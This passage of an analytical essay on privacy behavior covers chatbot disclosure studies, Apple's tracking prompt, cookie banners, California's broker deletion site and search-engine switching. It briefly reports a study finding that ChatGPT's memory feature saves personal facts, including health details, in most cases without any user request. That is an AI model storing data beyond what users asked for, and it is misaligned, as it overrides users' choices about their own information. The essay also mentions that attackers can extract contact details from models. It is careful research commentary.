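Heavier use could produce the same rise even if users stayed just as careful. If 22% of a person's messages contain personal data, the chance of disclosing something in a given month is about 71% for someone who sends five messages and about 92% for someone who sends ten.

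Zaman and Garimella's results favor this explanation. They looked at each person's messages in order, however many there were, and found that on average 52% of the messages with personal information fell in the first half of a person's history. If people had become less guarded, more would have fallen in the second half. The study's donors came from other countries, so the comparison is not exact.

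People may still disclose more toward the end of a single long chat. Mollaeefar and colleagues found that 60% of the disclosures in the longest conversations they studied came in the last quarter of the conversation. They suggest that people may lose sight of privacy as a conversation deepens, but acknowledge that people may also explain a problem first and supply the details later. Their method also raises the last quarter's share in chats with few messages. In a two-message chat, the second message always falls in the last quarter, so half of the disclosures would be counted there even if they were spread evenly.

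### What people reveal without stating it

Users can reveal personal traits without stating them. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which people described themselves, then asked an AI model to guess each person's country, gender and age group from the rest. It got the country right for about 81% of people and the gender for about 76%, though always guessing "male" would have been right for 66%. Much of the information it used was in the first 5% of a person's messages.

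The model also relied on stereotypes. It misidentified about half of the women as men, often because they asked technical questions, and placed no one aged 45 or over in the right age group. Users who think one more message makes no difference are therefore partly right about traits that affect everything they write, such as their language.

Zaman and Garimella could compare chats and searches directly for 212 of the Indian donors, who had also donated their Google and YouTube histories. The model guessed age, education and voting preference best from ChatGPT logs, income and gender best from Google searches, and religion best from YouTube searches. These results only partly support Christakis's argument that chats reveal more than searches do. Someone who is careful with a chatbot but not with a search engine gains little protection, at least against this kind of profiling.

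ChatGPT also saves facts that users never asked it to save. Zaman and Hoque examined the notes that its memory feature keeps for later conversations, and in over 95% of cases the user's previous message contained no request such as "remember this". The researchers' software may have missed some requests that were worded differently, but a saved note about someone's health is still poor evidence that they chose to have it saved.

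### Leaks from the models

*The privacy paradox of LLMs* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared what people fear with what AI models leak. The researchers showed that attackers could extract email addresses and phone numbers from popular models with high success rates. They also interviewed 20 people and surveyed 204. Participants were very concerned about such leaks and knew little about where the models' training data came from, but kept using the models because they found them useful. Many were cynical about privacy.

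Cheng and colleagues see a discrepancy between concern and behavior here, but a model can learn a person's phone number from a web page even if she has never used a chatbot, and quitting would not remove it from the model. In privacy calculus terms, the chance that the model reveals her number is nearly the same whether or not she uses the chatbot, so worrying about it gives her little reason to stop. Quitting would protect her only from leaks of what she types herself.

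### When refusing takes one tap

Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to show a prompt asking users for permission before tracking them across other companies' apps. Apple previously permitted tracking unless the user had opted out. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026) note in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* that users can also stop apps from asking at all.

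Apple's switch from opt-out to opt-in tracking comes close to a test of whether people had accepted tracking out of indifference, because the tracking stayed the same while refusing it became much easier. *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, which draws on billions of ad views in 19 countries, found that the switch reduced the share of Apple traffic that advertisers could track in the United States. Estimates of how many people allow tracking vary widely.

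| Reported by | Period | Share allowing tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Flurry Analytics, in IAPP's *Apple gets 4% US opt-in rate under ATT* | 2021 | 4% in the United States, 12% worldwide |
| PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site | 2021 | 11% to 15% |
| AppsFlyer, which sells ad measurement | About four years after launch | 50% worldwide |
| Adjust (2026), which also sells ad measurement | Early 2026 | 38% worldwide, up from 35% a year earlier |

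The companies measure different things. Adjust counts only users who let apps ask to track them. If 30 of every 100 iPhone users blocked all requests, a 38% rate among the other 70 would mean that about 27 of the 100 allowed tracking. Flurry's low figures may include people whom no app had yet asked. AppsFlyer and Adjust both serve advertisers, who would like to hear that tracking is recovering.

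Even by Adjust's count, 62% of answers are refusals. Some may come from people who don't care and tap either button. If such people split evenly, they account for at most 38 of every 62 refusals, so at least 24% of all answers are refusals by people who would rather not be tracked. That is more than three times the 7% of British chatbot users who had opted out of training. The gap has other causes, since few of the British users knew about the setting or worried about training. But it makes inaction weak evidence of indifference when users have to find a menu to refuse.

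The word "track" may also discourage people from consenting. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *ATT vs. Personalized Ads*, point out that Apple makes other companies use it but uses different wording to ask for consent to personalized ads in its own apps.

A resigned user who expects apps to track her anyway may well still tap "no" on a tracking prompt, because she loses nothing by refusing. Responses to the prompt show what people want when refusing has no downside, but researchers would have to ask them whether they think refusing works.

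The rise in consent since 2021 is just as ambiguous. AppsFlyer attributes it to growing confidence among users, while Adjust's *ATT opt-in rates* (2025) attributes part of it to better-designed prompts and messages. Privacy fatigue would also predict a rise, as people tire of answering. The rate could also rise without anyone changing their mind. If 12 of 100 people allow tracking and 68 of the others later block all requests, the rate rises from 12% to 38% because it counts only the 32 who still get them.

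People's responses to cookie banners are consistent with their responses to Apple's prompt. The small field experiment by Nouwens and colleagues suggests that roughly a fifth of visitors would refuse cookies if the button was in front of them but not if it took another click. These visitors can't have cared very much, but they were not indifferent, and someone who believed refusing was completely futile would have had no reason to refuse in either case.

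### One refusal for many companies

Some newer tools let a person refuse many companies at once. Global Privacy Control is a signal that a browser sends to every website, asking it not to sell or share the visitor's data, and California requires companies to honor it. The number of people sending the signal is weak evidence of how many chose to refuse, because some browsers, including DuckDuckGo's and Brave's, send it by default, and people may have picked those browsers for their speed or ad blocking.

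In January 2026 California also opened a website where residents can use a single request to ask all registered data brokers to delete their data. Brokers had to begin acting on the requests in August. The website addresses Solove's objection that people can write only to companies they have heard of. The requests don't cover companies that collect data from their own customers, so they won't remove anything a person typed into ChatGPT or Google.

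California's deletion site makes refusing easy only for people who know about it. An iPhone user has to answer Apple's prompt before continuing, but Californians have to hear of the site, visit it and prove that they live in the state. A low sign-up rate would therefore be weak evidence of indifference, as is the low opt-out rate for chatbot training. If the state sent the form to every household, the share who ignored it would be better evidence.

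### Changing search engines

According to beSpacific's *What Every Search Engine Really Knows About You* (2026), DuckDuckGo reported a sharp rise in American installs of its app after Google added more AI to its search engine in May 2026, with daily growth peaking at 30.5%. The account comes from Private Internet Access, which sells a privacy service, and DuckDuckGo also had an interest in publicizing the figure.

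A jump in installs can be large for a small company and still barely affect the market. For example, if a search app had a million users and normally gained 10,000 a day (both numbers are invented), a day with 30.5% more installs would bring 3,050 extra people, or 0.3% of its users, and some would go back to Google within a week. StatCounter, which uses web traffic to estimate market shares, estimated that Google handled about nine in ten searches worldwide in 2025 and DuckDuckGo under one in a hundred.

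Those shares seem inconsistent with what people tell pollsters. In Pew's 2023 survey, more than half of the most knowledgeable Americans said they had used a browser or search engine that doesn't track them. Some may have tried one once, or counted a browser's private mode. Others may have returned to Google because they preferred its results or because it was already set up on their phone.

Privacy was only one possible reason for the new installs. A change to AI in search triggered them, so some people may have wanted plain links, and others may have read about DuckDuckGo in the news that week. Those who left for privacy must have thought leaving would help, so they were not resigned about search at that point. Installs can't show whether they had been resigned a month earlier, which matters to anyone hoping to reverse resignation.

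### People who never read the news

Browsing records suggest another reason people don't act, which is that they haven't read about the danger. *What breach?* (Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia, 2020) examined browsing histories from 303 people's home computers. Only 16% visited a page about any of six major security incidents between 2014 and 2017. Of 59 people who probably had a credit report with Equifax, 15 read about the breach that exposed the records of almost 150 million of its customers.

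The browsing records don't cover television, conversations or phones, and a follow-up survey of 109 participants suggested that the records captured about 57% of people's browsing. Even so, Bhagavatula and colleagues found awareness remarkably low, which weakens the idea that a stream of bad news has worn everybody down. But someone numb to the subject, as Grover and Widera describe, would also skip articles about it, and her browsing history would look like that of someone who never came across them.

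Of those who did read about an incident, 73% went on to read more about it or about security in general. They were more likely to do so if the article where they learned of it had a positive tone. This gives some support to Grover and Widera's view that reporting should offer people a way to respond.

Researchers could learn much more by surveying the people whose records they hold. Karnam and colleagues surveyed their 300 donors, but asked mainly how often they used chatbots and for what. If they had added the two questions that identify resigned people, they could have compared what resigned donors typed with what the other donors typed.
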